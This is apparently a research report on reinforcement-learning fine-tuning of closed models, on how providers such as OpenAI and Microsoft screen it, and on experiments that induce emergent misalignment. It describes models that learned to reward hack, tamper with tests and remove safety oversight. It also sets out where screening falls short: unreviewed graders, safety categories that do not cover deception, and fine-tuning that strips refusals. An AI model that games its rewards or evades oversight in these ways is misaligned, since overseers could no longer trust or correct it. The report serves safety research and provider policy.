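# Researcher-directed reinforcement learning on closed AI models: misuse risk and provider screening

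## How reward access works and why it is hard to screen

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer sets by training. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model and train it further. A closed model's weights stay with its provider, the company that runs it, and other people can use the model only through the provider's service. Bucknall and Trager, in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, say that most frontier models (the most capable of their time) have been closed off because of commercial concerns and a growing worry about misuse. They note that this limits outside safety researchers to the access that a provider chooses to give.

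Some providers offer fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model for a particular purpose, and run it on their own machines. In supervised fine-tuning, the customer uploads example answers and the model learns to imitate them. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, and training shifts it towards those that score higher. The rule, program or model that scores the answers is the reward function. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the guide to a service that the company is now winding down, calls this a "grader". Customers have reward access if they can use their own reward function to train a model with RL.

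Some safety researchers want reward access to the strongest closed models, often to produce misbehaviour and study it. Others could use the same access to remove a model's safeguards (its trained refusals and the filters and monitoring around it) or draw out dangerous abilities. Providers therefore screen what customers do, which can hinder the research. When OpenAI first opened its service widely, a post for safety researchers, *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, warned that the default moderation might obstruct some safety work.

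### One step of reinforcement learning

A supervised example pairs a prompt with the answer the customer wants, and each training step makes that answer more likely. An RL example needs only the prompt, sometimes with reference information for the reward function to use.

*Token Buncher* (Feng, Wang et al., 2026) divides an RL step into four stages. First, the model writes several answers to a prompt, called rollouts. (If the model acts in a computer environment, a rollout is a whole sequence of actions.) The reward function then scores each rollout. Next, the training program uses the scores to compute each rollout's advantage, which measures how much better or worse it did than a baseline. Finally, the program updates the weights so that rollouts with a high advantage become more likely and those with a low advantage become less likely.

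Methods differ mainly in the baseline. An older and widely used one trains a second model, typically about as large as the first, to estimate what score to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the developer DeepSeek, dropped the second model and compared each rollout with the others written for the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the group's scores spread around their mean. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) still gives this formula, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other.

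Under this method, all the tokens (words or fragments of words) in a rollout share one advantage, so the update does not separate the part of an answer that earned the score from the rest. *DeepSeekMath* also added a penalty that discourages the model from drifting far from a reference copy. The program repeats the whole cycle over many prompts, and the changes add up.

### Two reward functions and one prompt file

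Suppose two customers upload the same unanswerable question. The model writes four rollouts, admitting in two that it does not know and inventing an answer in the other two. The first customer's reward function gives 1 to an admission and 0 to an invented answer, and the second customer's does the reverse. In both cases the group mean is 0.5, and because every score is 0.5 away from the mean, the standard deviation is also 0.5.

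| Rollout | Reward, first customer | Advantage | Reward, second customer | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | 1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Admission | 1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Bluff | 0 | −1 | 1 | +1 |
| Bluff | 0 | −1 | 1 | +1 |

Both customers uploaded the same prompt file and got the same four rollouts in this first step. Only their reward functions differed, so the first customer's model became slightly more likely to admit ignorance and the second's slightly more likely to bluff.

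The exact formula matters very little. Some programs compute the standard deviation slightly differently, which would turn +1 and −1 into +0.87 and −0.87. Feng and colleagues describe another method that subtracts the average of the other rollouts without dividing by the standard deviation, which gives +2/3 and −2/3. Neither variant changes the signs, which set the direction of training.

The size of the advantage matters when a behaviour is rare. If one rollout in a group of four is a bluff and bluffs earn the reward, its advantage is about +1.7. In a group of 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*, a lone bluff would get about +7.9. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages on prompts where nearly all answers score alike. So a behaviour that a provider would seldom see before training can become common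 after it. But if no rollout contains a bluff, all the scores are equal, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that prompt. OpenAI likewise tells its customers that RL cannot improve a model whose success rate at a task is 0%.

This limits what a provider can learn from the training data. In supervised fine-tuning, the upload usually contains the behaviour the customer wants, because the model learns by copying it. In RL, it need not. Feng and colleagues count this as a practical advantage for an attacker, who does not have to supply harmful answers. A provider that reads the prompt file learns what the training is about, but not which behaviour it will reward. A file full of dangerous requests deserves closer review, but a team that wanted to strengthen a model's refusals might upload much the same file. The provider cannot tell from the data alone whether the training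 will strengthen or weaken those refusals.

### Why a researcher would want RL

A model organism is a model trained to show a particular misbehaviour so that researchers can study it. The term comes from biology, and a talk titled *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* compares the work to recreating a disease in mice to understand it. Researchers also use model organisms to test interpretability tools, which read a model's internal workings. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which someone plants a behaviour in a model and others see whether the tools can recover it.

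Researchers make most model organisms by supervised fine-tuning. This requires few resources and is enough to show that a model can learn a behaviour from examples, but it provides little evidence about whether the behaviour would arise on its own. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a research agenda from the AI developer Anthropic, ranks demonstrations by realism. At the lowest level, the model misbehaves because researchers trained or prompted it to. At the next, the misbehaviour emerges in a set-up that makes it likely. Above that, it emerges in training much like what developers ordinarily do, and at the highest level it emerges despite training meant to discourage it. The amount of artificial steering an experiment needs is a rough measure of how far the failure is from arising on its own.

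RL becomes relevant at the upper part of that scale. A researcher can reward an ordinary goal, such as code that passes its tests, and watch whether the model starts to cheat. Scoring well on a reward function without doing what its author intended is called reward hacking. If the model learns to cheat through its own rollouts, the experiment provides some evidence about what causes cheating, which training on example answers that already contain the cheating cannot do. However, one reader commenting on the original post of *Model Organisms of Misalignment* doubted that model organisms, at least early ones, would be strong evidence of how things will go in the wild.

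There is also some evidence that supervised fine-tuning produces poor test models. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, built 61 model organisms with seven training methods and matched them so that each planted habit showed up about equally often. The success of interpretability tools still varied widely. The habit was often harder to detect when the team worked it into the developer's own data for a late stage of training instead of adding it afterwards. Wang and colleagues re-examined 80 published organisms and found that their chat quality had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's, and that they scored 46.7% on a measure of how closely their written reasoning resembled the original's. Retraining them with direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, recovered much of the loss.

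Their results establish that the training method matters, but neither team tried RL, so it is only a reasonable guess that RL would produce more lifelike organisms. The models they compared were also very small, with one or two billion weights. The Anthropic agenda suggests that the most worrying failures need several abilities at once, such as deceptive reasoning and a grasp of the model's own situation, which is a fair argument for working on the strongest models available, many of them closed. But not every project needs reward access. For researchers without the computing power for RL, the same agenda recommends drawing many answers from a model and keeping the one that scores best, which imitates some of the pressure of RL without changing the weights.

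### Two worries about misuse

An attacker with reward access could train a model to stop refusing dangerous tasks it can already do, or to get better at the tasks themselves. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI handled these two risks in separate training stages when it tested its open-weight model gpt-oss. The risks interact because, as Feng and colleagues point out, a model without refusals is of limited use to a serious attacker if the training has also damaged its reasoning. They report that RL does less of this damage than supervised fine-tuning.

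The first worry predates reward access. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten supervised examples for less than $0.20, which raised the share of harmful test requests it fully carried out from 1.8% to 88.8%. OpenAI's data moderation did not stop the training. Fine-tuning on an ordinary, harmless dataset also raised the share, from 5.5% to 31.8%. OpenAI has since added checks, including a safety evaluation. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found this evaluation recorded in a training job's log, but outsiders could not see how it worked.

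Developers already use RL to raise models' abilities. *DeepSeekMath* used it to raise a small model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 46.8% to 51.7%. The model's score on a Chinese mathematics test also rose, from 84.6% to 88.8%, although the training used no questions from that test. These gains are moderate, and the rule about a 0% success rate applies here too. RL can make a model reliable at something it now does only occasionally, so how much a customer could add to a dangerous ability depends a good deal on how close the model already is to having it.

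A provider can probably notice more easily when a model has stopped refusing forbidden requests, because it can send the trained model such requests and count how many it answers. A gain in ability is harder to judge, because a customer who rewards correct answers in chemistry or computer security may be using the service as intended.

### Where a provider can check

A provider can start by vetting customers, which means checking who they are and what they want the access for before granting it. The provider then knows the customer's institution, track record and stated purpose, and has someone to hold responsible. But vetting cannot show what a particular training run will produce, and honest customers also have accidents, as the 2023 experiment with a harmless dataset showed.

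The provider can next screen the upload, which in RL consists of the prompts and the reward function. The prompts reveal the subject of the training, and the reward function can reveal which behaviour is being encouraged, as it clearly would in the admission-and-bluff example. Many reward functions are harder to interpret. If a language model does the scoring, nobody can fully work out its judgements from its instructions. A function that scores only the final result doesn't specify how the model should reach it. OpenAI warns customers about reward hacking because a model can learn harmful behaviour even from an innocent reward function. If a service let customers compute the scores on their own machines and send back only numbers, the provider couldn't inspect the reward function at all. A provider can avoid this by allowing only certain types of reward function, as OpenAI has done, but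 researchers then can't run experiments that need other types.

While training runs, the provider can look at the rollouts and their scores, which together reveal much about what the training rewards, even if the scoring rule is hidden. Anyone who saw two admissions with a score of 0 and two bluffs with a score of 1 would conclude that the training rewards bluffing, and would see bluffs become more frequent over later steps. But there are too many rollouts for any staff to read, and automatic classifiers make mistakes. *DeepSeekMath* used about 144,000 questions and 64 rollouts for each, so a single pass through such a set yields some 9.2 million rollouts. The rollouts also cover only the customer's prompts, so they won't show whether the training changes how the model behaves on other subjects.

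By testing the trained model, the provider can examine what the training did instead of guessing at intentions. Testing catches accidental damage as well as deliberate damage, but it covers only the situations that the test's designers included. Qi and colleagues produced a model that fully carried out 4.2% of harmful requests on the plain test and 63.3% under a condition that the plain test did not include. A test of refusals will also miss a model that has become more capable but refuses as before. Researchers who build model organisms train them to misbehave on purpose and expect them to fail a safety test, so the provider cannot tell from a failure whether a researcher or an attacker trained the model.

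Because a closed model runs on the provider's machines, the provider can monitor the requests people send to it after training, block answers, and withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this once somebody has downloaded the weights. How customers use a model is the most direct evidence of their purpose, but the provider sees it only after the model has been trained, and it can't take back an answer that has got past its filters. The evidence can also be ambiguous. A researcher who probes a model organism for dangerous behaviour may send the same requests as somebody who wants to use the answers, and the provider has to rely on what it knows about the customer to tell them apart.

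## OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning service and its safety checks, 2024–2026

OpenAI announced reinforcement fine-tuning in December 2024 as an alpha programme, a trial before general release. According to Neowin's *Microsoft announces major update to model fine-tuning in Azure AI Foundry*, early testers reported a 40% improvement over the standard model, though this figure is hard to interpret without knowing the tasks. In May 2025 OpenAI opened the service to general use for one model, o4-mini, a small reasoning model it had released a month earlier. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer.

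For the next year, almost any customer who passed an identity check could train a closed OpenAI model with their own reward function. OpenAI also published an outline of its safety checks, which gives a fairly concrete picture of what a large provider examined. In May 2026, the company began to close the service.

### What a customer controlled

To start a job, a customer uploaded a training file of prompts and a smaller test file, wrote a grader, and chose a few settings, such as how much the model should reason. OpenAI allowed up to 50,000 training examples but advised customers to begin with several dozen to a few hundred.

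Customers could choose from several types of grader. The simplest compared the model's answer with a reference text and returned 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A code grader ran the customer's own Python program. A model grader had another OpenAI model score the answer using the customer's written instructions. Customers could also combine several graders with a formula.

OpenAI's guide works through a harmless case in which o4-mini learns to answer questions about a fictional company's security policy. The model has to give a verdict ("yes", "no" or "needs review") and explain it. A text check scores the verdict as 1 or 0, GPT-4o scores the explanation from 0 to 1, and the formula weights the two equally:

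reward = 0.5 × verdict score + 0.5 × explanation score

When the verdict and explanation have equal weight, an answer with the right verdict and a mediocre explanation (0.5) earns 0.75, while one with the wrong verdict and a top-rated explanation earns 0.5. If the customer instead put three-quarters of the weight on the explanation, the first answer would earn 0.625 and the second 0.75. Training would then favour good-looking explanations over correct verdicts, even with the same prompts and graders.

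Customers could also reward tool calls, which are a model's requests to run an outside program. They listed the tools available for each prompt and wrote a grader that scored the contents of the model's request. Researchers could therefore train which actions a model chose, as well as how it worded its answers.

While a job ran, the customer could follow the average reward, pause training to test the model, and then resume training. OpenAI saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, each time it ran the test prompts, and kept the three checkpoints with the highest test rewards. The customer then used the finished model through OpenAI's ordinary interface.

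This was enough for much safety research. A researcher could have run the admission-and-bluff experiment on it, or rewarded code for passing its tests and watched for cheating. Graders written for harmless purposes could also reward the wrong thing. An early user trained o4-mini to write jokes, scoring them separately for humour and for relevance to a given topic. The model began filling its jokes with lists of references to the topic, probably because the instructions for scoring relevance favoured them, and the jokes were not very funny.

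### Limits on the research

The identity check required someone at the customer's organisation to upload photographs of their face and an identity document. Approval could be immediate. The check did not establish why the customer wanted access, so it was much lighter than the vetting some people propose for researchers.

Customers could run RL only on o4-mini and, at least in 2025, only on single-turn tasks, in which the model answers one prompt and cannot hold a conversation or act in a computer environment. This ruled out experiments on misbehaviour that unfolds over many actions, such as an agent slowly sabotaging a software project. Researchers could still study a single bad decision, which is easier to score but less like the failures that worry people most.

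OpenAI also restricted the graders. Customers could not use human judges, other companies' models, or models they had fine-tuned. Python graders ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet connection and a limited set of software packages, and could not call a language model. A customer who had built a specialised deception detector could have used it only if it ran in that sandbox.

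Speed was another obstacle. In 2025 OpenAI let even heavy users run only four RL jobs a day by default, so an experiment with 40 runs, which is not many once a researcher adds comparison groups and repeats, would have needed at least ten days. A job with 14 training prompts took about two hours, although the training should have taken around 20 minutes. Preparation, data checks and the final safety evaluation took up much of the rest.

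The price was less of a barrier. OpenAI charged $100 per hour of training in 2025, plus the cost of any model grader. Its guide includes a sample log from a 20-step job, and the token counts imply that one step used about 500 rollouts and took 12 minutes. If the other steps were similar, the job produced about 10,000 rollouts in four hours and cost roughly $400 before grading, which many research groups and many attackers could afford.

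OpenAI may have been willing to lift its default moderation for some safety researchers, but the guide describes no exemption and no way to ask for one.

### The checks on a job

The first check was an automated screening of the training and test files, which began when the customer started a job, not when the files were uploaded. The guide cites "product safety reasons" for the screening but does not explain what the software checks for. Once a file had passed, the customer could reuse it without waiting.

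That approval applied to the file regardless of which grader the customer attached to it, so this check would have given the same result for both customers in the admission-and-bluff example.

After training, OpenAI tested the model in 13 safety categories. Each category had a pass threshold, and the company blocked the model from deployment if too many of its answers in any one category failed. The customer then received a message naming the categories the model had failed. OpenAI suggested that customers use this information to decide what to retrain and consult its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, for ideas about extra training data.

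This advice is sensible for a business whose customer-service model has learned an unwanted behaviour. It doesn't help a researcher who trained the behaviour in deliberately, since retraining the model until it passed would remove what they wanted to study. The guide gives no figures for the thresholds, so researchers could not tell in advance how much misbehaviour OpenAI would allow before blocking a model. OpenAI did not bill for time spent on safety evaluations, but it did bill for the training that came before them, so a researcher whose model failed had probably already paid for its training.

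When a customer paused a training job, OpenAI's platform also saved a snapshot of the model, which had to go through the normal safety screening before the customer could use it. This screening was needed because an unfinished model may already have stopped refusing harmful requests. It also affected researchers studying how a misbehaviour develops, who would need several snapshots from one run. OpenAI might release the early snapshots but block the later ones, where the behaviour had become strong enough to study.

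### What the 13 categories cover

The categories fall into a few groups by subject:

| Subject | OpenAI's categories |
|---|---|
| Hatred and threats | hate; hate/threatening; harassment/threatening |
| Violence | violence |
| Self-harm | self-harm/intent; self-harm/instructions |
| Sexual content | sexual; sexual/minors |
| Harmful guidance | illicit; advice |
| Protected data | sensitive; highly-sensitive |
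| Ideology | propaganda |

None of the categories is named for deception, sabotage or reward hacking, and the published descriptions mostly don't cover these behaviours either. "Illicit" covers advice on breaking the law, which might include advice on committing fraud, but it doesn't cover a model lying to its own user. The descriptions of "advice", "propaganda" and the two data categories are vaguer, because they refer only to content that violates OpenAI's policies, and one of them could conceivably cover some kinds of dishonesty. But nothing in the wording suggests a test of whether the model tells the truth, does the work it claims to have done, or cheats on a task.

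The list resembles one for content moderation. A reviewer can decide whether a passage is hateful or sexual by reading it. Deception is harder to judge because the reviewer has to know what is true and sometimes what the model had been told. Reward hacking is harder still, since a program that cheats on its tests can look ordinary to anyone who doesn't know what was requested.

The 13 categories therefore affected researchers unevenly. A model organism that bluffed about its knowledge could plausibly pass them all, but one that gave criminal advice would probably fail, as would a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful ones.

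OpenAI's evaluation was best suited to detecting when a model had stopped refusing harmful requests. All 13 categories concern what the model is willing to produce, and none measures its skill at chemistry or computer intrusion. That gap mattered less for a small model like o4-mini than it would for a stronger one, but a provider would need to add to the published list before relying on it for a frontier model.

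OpenAI did not present the evaluation as complete. It told customers to run their own tests and check the model's behaviour on representative prompts before deploying it, partly because the model might have learned to exploit the grader. This left customers to detect reward hacking. That works when the customer wants an honest model, because a business would want to know if its medical assistant had learned to produce high scores instead of correct diagnoses. However, it offers no protection against a customer who rewarded the bad behaviour on purpose.

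### Whether OpenAI reviewed the graders

The guide describes screening of the files and an evaluation of the model. It mentions no safety review of graders, which customers submitted separately in the job's configuration. The platform did report grader errors, such as a crashed program or an answer the grader could not read, but these reports were meant to help customers fix faults.

OpenAI may have carried out reviews it didn't disclose, since companies don't publish all their security measures and OpenAI had good reasons to keep some of its own private. It had nearly everything it needed for a review. Every grader ran on OpenAI's machines, so the company held the full code or instructions for each one. At regular points in each job, the platform also stored the test prompts with the model's answers and the scores.

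A review would have been most informative for model graders, because customers wrote the scoring instructions in ordinary language. In the security-policy example, the instructions state what gets full marks and what gets none, and a reader can understand their purpose in a minute. Code graders take more effort to review. Reviewers also need to check the formula that combines the graders' scores, because individually harmless graders can have quite different effects depending on how a customer combines them.

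If OpenAI did not review graders, its main protection against harmful RL was the 13 categories, and deceptive behaviour could fall outside them.

### How OpenAI is closing the service

OpenAI is withdrawing the service by both retiring the model and closing the fine-tuning platform. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced on 22 April 2026 that it would shut down a group of older models on 23 October, including o4-mini and the versions of it that customers had trained.

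OpenAI began closing the platform on 7 May 2026, when it stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one. From 2 July it also turned away organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. A later version of OpenAI's notice still announces the closure, so the company had not abandoned the plan by then.

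The January date applies to fine-tuning in general, but RL was due to end earlier. OpenAI offered RL only on o4-mini, so customers would lose it when that model shut down. If the company kept to its schedule, RL on OpenAI's own platform ended on 23 October 2026, about eleven weeks before the last supervised jobs. One developer pointed out in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that o4-mini already had a shutdown date.

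OpenAI said it was retiring the older models to improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose between models. It gave no reason in its notice about the fine-tuning platform or in the email to customers quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, another forum post. The person who posted the email guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money.

None of these sources links the closure to misuse, and the timetable is mild evidence against an emergency. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, but reserves the right to move faster when safety or compliance requires it. It gave o4-mini customers six months and a day, and active users of the fine-tuning platform eight months. If OpenAI had discovered serious abuse, it probably would not have let existing customers continue for so long, although the cost of screening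 could have been one of several reasons for the closure.

When OpenAI retires o4-mini, researchers lose finished work as well as future experiments. They cannot download a model organism trained on OpenAI's service, so after the shutdown nobody can repeat a test on the same model or try a new interpretability method on its answers. Records of the RL jobs may also be lost, because the platform stored their prompts, answers and scores in a separate evaluations product, which OpenAI scheduled to become read-only on 31 October 2026 and to close on 30 November.

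### What customers can still train

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, Foundry, so RL on those models did not end everywhere at once. Muralidharan (2025) announced the general availability of RL for o4-mini on Foundry on 10 September 2025. In spring 2026, Microsoft moved RL for GPT-5, a stronger model, from preview to general availability, but only for customers it approves (Microsoft, 2026). In its guide to the service, Microsoft describes this access as "by invitation only" and tells interested customers to contact their account team.

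Microsoft planned to retire the standard o4-mini on 16 October 2026, according to its retirement schedule. New customers can't train the model from that date, but existing customers can continue for at least six months afterward. The schedule gives no separate end date for GPT-5 training, but Microsoft's general rule is that training remains available at least until the standard model retires.

| Model | Provider | Who can run RL on it in December 2026, if the schedules held | End of training |
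|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | OpenAI | Nobody | 23 October 2026 |
| o4-mini | Microsoft | Existing customers | 16 April 2027 at the earliest |
| GPT-5 | Microsoft | Customers with an invitation | 6 February 2027 at the earliest |

Going by these dates, newcomers have needed an invitation to run RL on an OpenAI model since mid-October 2026. The models still on offer are also no longer OpenAI's best. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and OpenAI planned to remove it from its own service on 11 December 2026. Safety researchers cannot use either company's standard offer to study how today's strongest models respond to RL.

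Microsoft documents its safety checks in less detail. *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes extra steps to detect harmful content in the training data and in the trained model's output. It names GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4, and it predates the RL service. Microsoft probably applies similar checks to o4-mini and GPT-5, but its RL guide doesn't mention any. In a separate announcement, Microsoft stated that a paused job produces a model the customer can deploy after a safety evaluation, much as a paused job at OpenAI did.

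Microsoft is testing a feature called an endpoint grader that would make screening harder than it was at OpenAI. The service sends each answer to a computer the customer chooses, which sends back a score. Safety researchers could use their own detectors or any programming language, but Microsoft would be unable to inspect the reward function. The feature is still in private preview, which limits this problem to a small group of customers.

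Microsoft has also begun offering training on its own closed models. Microsoft's *Frontier Tuning* (2026) introduced a service on 2 June that applies RL to a customer's own data and processes, and Microsoft now advertises customised versions of its MAI models. One customer, Optimizely, reports that tuning raised a model's score on a test of writing code for website experiments from 66.1 to 83.6. This figure comes from a testimonial on a sales page, which doesn't show how much of the gain came from RL. The page describes no safety checks.

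CIO (2026) tagged an article about Frontier Tuning with Nova Forge, Amazon Web Services' own customisation service. The tag shows that Amazon and the provider of Frontier Tuning are competing for the same customers, but not who can run RL on Amazon's models or what Amazon checks.

Microsoft also plans to offer "MAI Licensed Weights" to some customers, at first by dealing with them directly. If this means that customers will receive the weights, Microsoft will be able to choose those customers carefully and bind them by contract, but it will lose the control it has when it runs the model itself.

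## Experiments that train models to misbehave on purpose

In 2025 Betley and colleagues, a team from outside the large AI developers, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of insecure code. Afterwards the model also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour.

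Researchers have since trained many other models to misbehave, to see which misbehavior spreads and how to stop it. OpenAI and Anthropic have used RL to do this to their own models. Outside teams have relied heavily on supervised fine-tuning, either through OpenAI's service or on open-weight models.

### Two outside experiments on OpenAI models

GPT-4o is a closed model, so Betley and colleagues could train it only through OpenAI. A later paper, *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), reports that 20% of the trained model's answers were misaligned, rising to 65% when the questions resembled coding tasks.

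Two comparison runs helped narrow down the cause. One model learned from secure code. The other learned from the same insecure code, but in its training examples the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither model became broadly misaligned, so the insecure code was apparently not enough by itself. Betley and colleagues suggested that the second model stayed well behaved because its answers made sense without any bad intent. They published the newest version in *Nature* in 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

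The later paper complicates the second comparison. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model, on the same teaching examples. It gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions came with a similar teaching context. The researchers call this conditional misalignment, because the misbehaviour appears only in contexts that resemble the training. GPT-4o hardly showed it, at 0.3%.

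*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor et al., 2025), the other outside experiment, found emergent misalignment after supervised training on reward hacking, so the effect is not limited to insecure code. Both experiments trained models on example answers, so neither required reward access.

The percentages in this field should be read with some caution. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that researchers typically test for emergent misalignment with at most fifty questions, and sometimes fewer than ten, so the rates are sensitive to the choice of questions. Some misalignment also appears after training on harmless material. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence, describes models trained on statements of unusual taste with no malicious content. They gave misaligned answers 5.88% and 4.52% of the time, about the same as the 4.01% another team found after training a model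 on bad code. A rate of 20% is harder to attribute to fine-tuning in general, although the models differed.

### OpenAI rewards wrong answers

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) tested whether RL could cause the same effect. The OpenAI researchers used two versions of o3-mini, a small reasoning model. One had gone through normal safety training, and the other was helpful-only, though it still refused some requests.

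The team ran RL in four domains: code, health, law and car maintenance. A model grader rewarded insecure code in the first domain and inaccurate answers in the other three. For comparison, they repeated the training with a grader that rewarded accurate answers.

The researchers then asked each trained model 44 questions, most of them unrelated to its training. Ten concerned health, seven invited unethical advice and seven asked for the model's opinions. The rest covered topics such as dangerous activities, power and users in distress. An answer counted as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. Expressing a wish for more power was not enough. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the researchers read a sample of the worst from every model they called misaligned.

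Models rewarded for wrong answers became more misaligned as training continued. They also became less coherent, so the team reported results from the latest saved version in which fewer than 5% of answers were incoherent. Even with that limit, they found significant misalignment in many of the domains, and it was substantially worse in the helpful-only models than in the safety-trained ones.

In the supervised experiments, the trained model might simply have absorbed the character behind its training examples, since researchers often produce bad examples by telling another language model to answer incorrectly. This result answers that objection because an RL grader gives the model only a score, with no example answers to imitate. Wang and colleagues conclude that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has an internal representation of it. The models'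 written reasoning fits this idea. The original o3-mini often stated in its reasoning that it was ChatGPT, while models rewarded for wrong answers sometimes adopted another character, such as a "bad boy persona".

#### Why the helpful-only models became worse

In the same team's supervised experiments on GPT-4o, the helpful-only and safety-trained versions had learned from identical example answers and become similarly misaligned.

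In RL, a model learns from its own answers. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more in RL than in supervised fine-tuning. A helpful-only model is more likely than a safety-trained one to write an openly harmful answer during training. If that answer is also wrong, the grader rewards it, and the model becomes more likely to write others like it. A safety-trained model can earn the same reward with milder wrong answers.

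The team presents this as a hypothesis, and the difference could have other causes. For example, helpful-only models may start out closer to misalignment. OpenAI's helpful-only GPT-4o scored 7% on the misalignment measure before any of this training, because it gave harmful answers in a few narrow areas. Whatever the cause, a provider's existing safety training seems to offer some protection against bad rewards, although the safety-trained models in this experiment still became misaligned.

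#### When cheating leaves the main test at zero

The same paper includes a second RL experiment, on a model from the o3-mini family that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. The grader did not detect when the model tampered with the tests meant to check its code. By the end of training, the model tried to cheat about 80% of the time. An otherwise identical model trained with a stricter grader almost never did.

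Both models scored 0% on the 44 questions, but the cheating model behaved worse on other tests. It was more likely to answer confidently when a question required a tool it did not have, and more likely to remove safety oversight when that helped it reach a goal. Both tendencies grew during training. It did not become more likely to invent facts about events that happened after its training data ended.

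GPT-4o also scored 0% on the 44 questions after supervised training on examples of cheating, but did worse on all three other tests. This differs from the result in *School of Reward Hacks*. The training examples may explain some of the difference, and Wang and colleagues also used a stricter definition of misalignment than Betley's team.

### Anthropic studies cheating in its own training

In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They studied models that learned to reward hack in a set-up close to the RL Anthropic uses for its Claude models. The set-up was more like ordinary development than OpenAI's first experiment, in which the graders rewarded wrong answers by design.

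According to Dubiński and colleagues, the misalignment spread beyond the cheating. Anthropic measured it in chat-like conversations and in agentic tasks, where a model acts over several steps. The tests included realistic sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming tool.

One attempted remedy was RL from human feedback, a common form of safety training that rewards answers people prefer. It reduced misalignment to zero in the chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the original effect remained on some agentic tests. Chat-like tests alone would have missed this remaining misalignment.

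Inoculation prompting worked better. Developers tell the model in its training prompts that the bad behaviour is acceptable, for example that reward hacking is allowed. MacDiarmid and colleagues think that models learn to associate cheating with malice from the text they first train on, and that permission to cheat breaks the association. The method reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has started using it to train Claude.

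The timing of the statement mattered. The main result came from runs that included the statement both while the model produced its rollouts and during the update. When the team instead added the statement to finished rollouts and then used supervised fine-tuning, the models remained misaligned, especially in agentic tests.

#### An outside test of the remedy

Dubiński and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting, but with supervised fine-tuning. Their models usually behaved much better on standard questions but could still misbehave when a later prompt resembled the inoculation statement. In some experiments, this happened even when the prompt gave the opposite instruction.

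The team then trained GPT-4.1 on answers it had generated itself, which is closer to RL. With the exact inoculation statement in the test prompt, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. Prompts that only resembled the statement no longer had any effect. The same approach helped DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, but not the smaller Qwen3-32B.

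Written reasoning also seemed to help. When DeepSeek-V3.1 learned from answers that included another model's reasoning, its rate under the exact statement fell from 18.4% to 3.1%. When the team removed the reasoning and kept only the final answers and the empty markers around them, the rate still fell to 6.3%, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than the content of the reasoning.

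These results give some reasons why the remedy might work better in Anthropic's RL than in the outside experiments. Dubiński and colleagues add that cheating on a task may be less closely linked to malice than their training material was. But they did not run RL, and they leave a full test to future work. An outsider could run one on an open-weight model, but testing whether the remedy leaves hidden misbehaviour in Claude means training Claude, which requires Anthropic's cooperation.

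### What customers could not reproduce

A customer could have run something close to the o3-mini experiment on o4-mini while OpenAI's RL service was open. But customers had no helpful-only version to compare against, so they could not have found that safety training made a difference in RL. They also had less choice of checkpoints. Wang and colleagues needed one from before the answers became incoherent, but the high-reward checkpoints that OpenAI's service kept would probably have come from later in training.

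The OpenAI team also examined its models' internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into separate features, some of which people can interpret. One feature in GPT-4o, which the team called the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on text from morally questionable characters. The team made the original model misaligned by strengthening this feature, and made misaligned models behave better by weakening it. The feature also became more active in some models that still scored 0% on the 44 questions. Outsiders cannot make such measurements on a closed model unless its provider gives them access to the model's internal activity.

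Anthropic's experiment would have been much harder to copy. After safety training, the misbehaviour persisted in agentic tasks, which OpenAI's single-turn service did not support. Customers also had no access to the training environments that a developer uses for its own models.

### Refused data and one exemption

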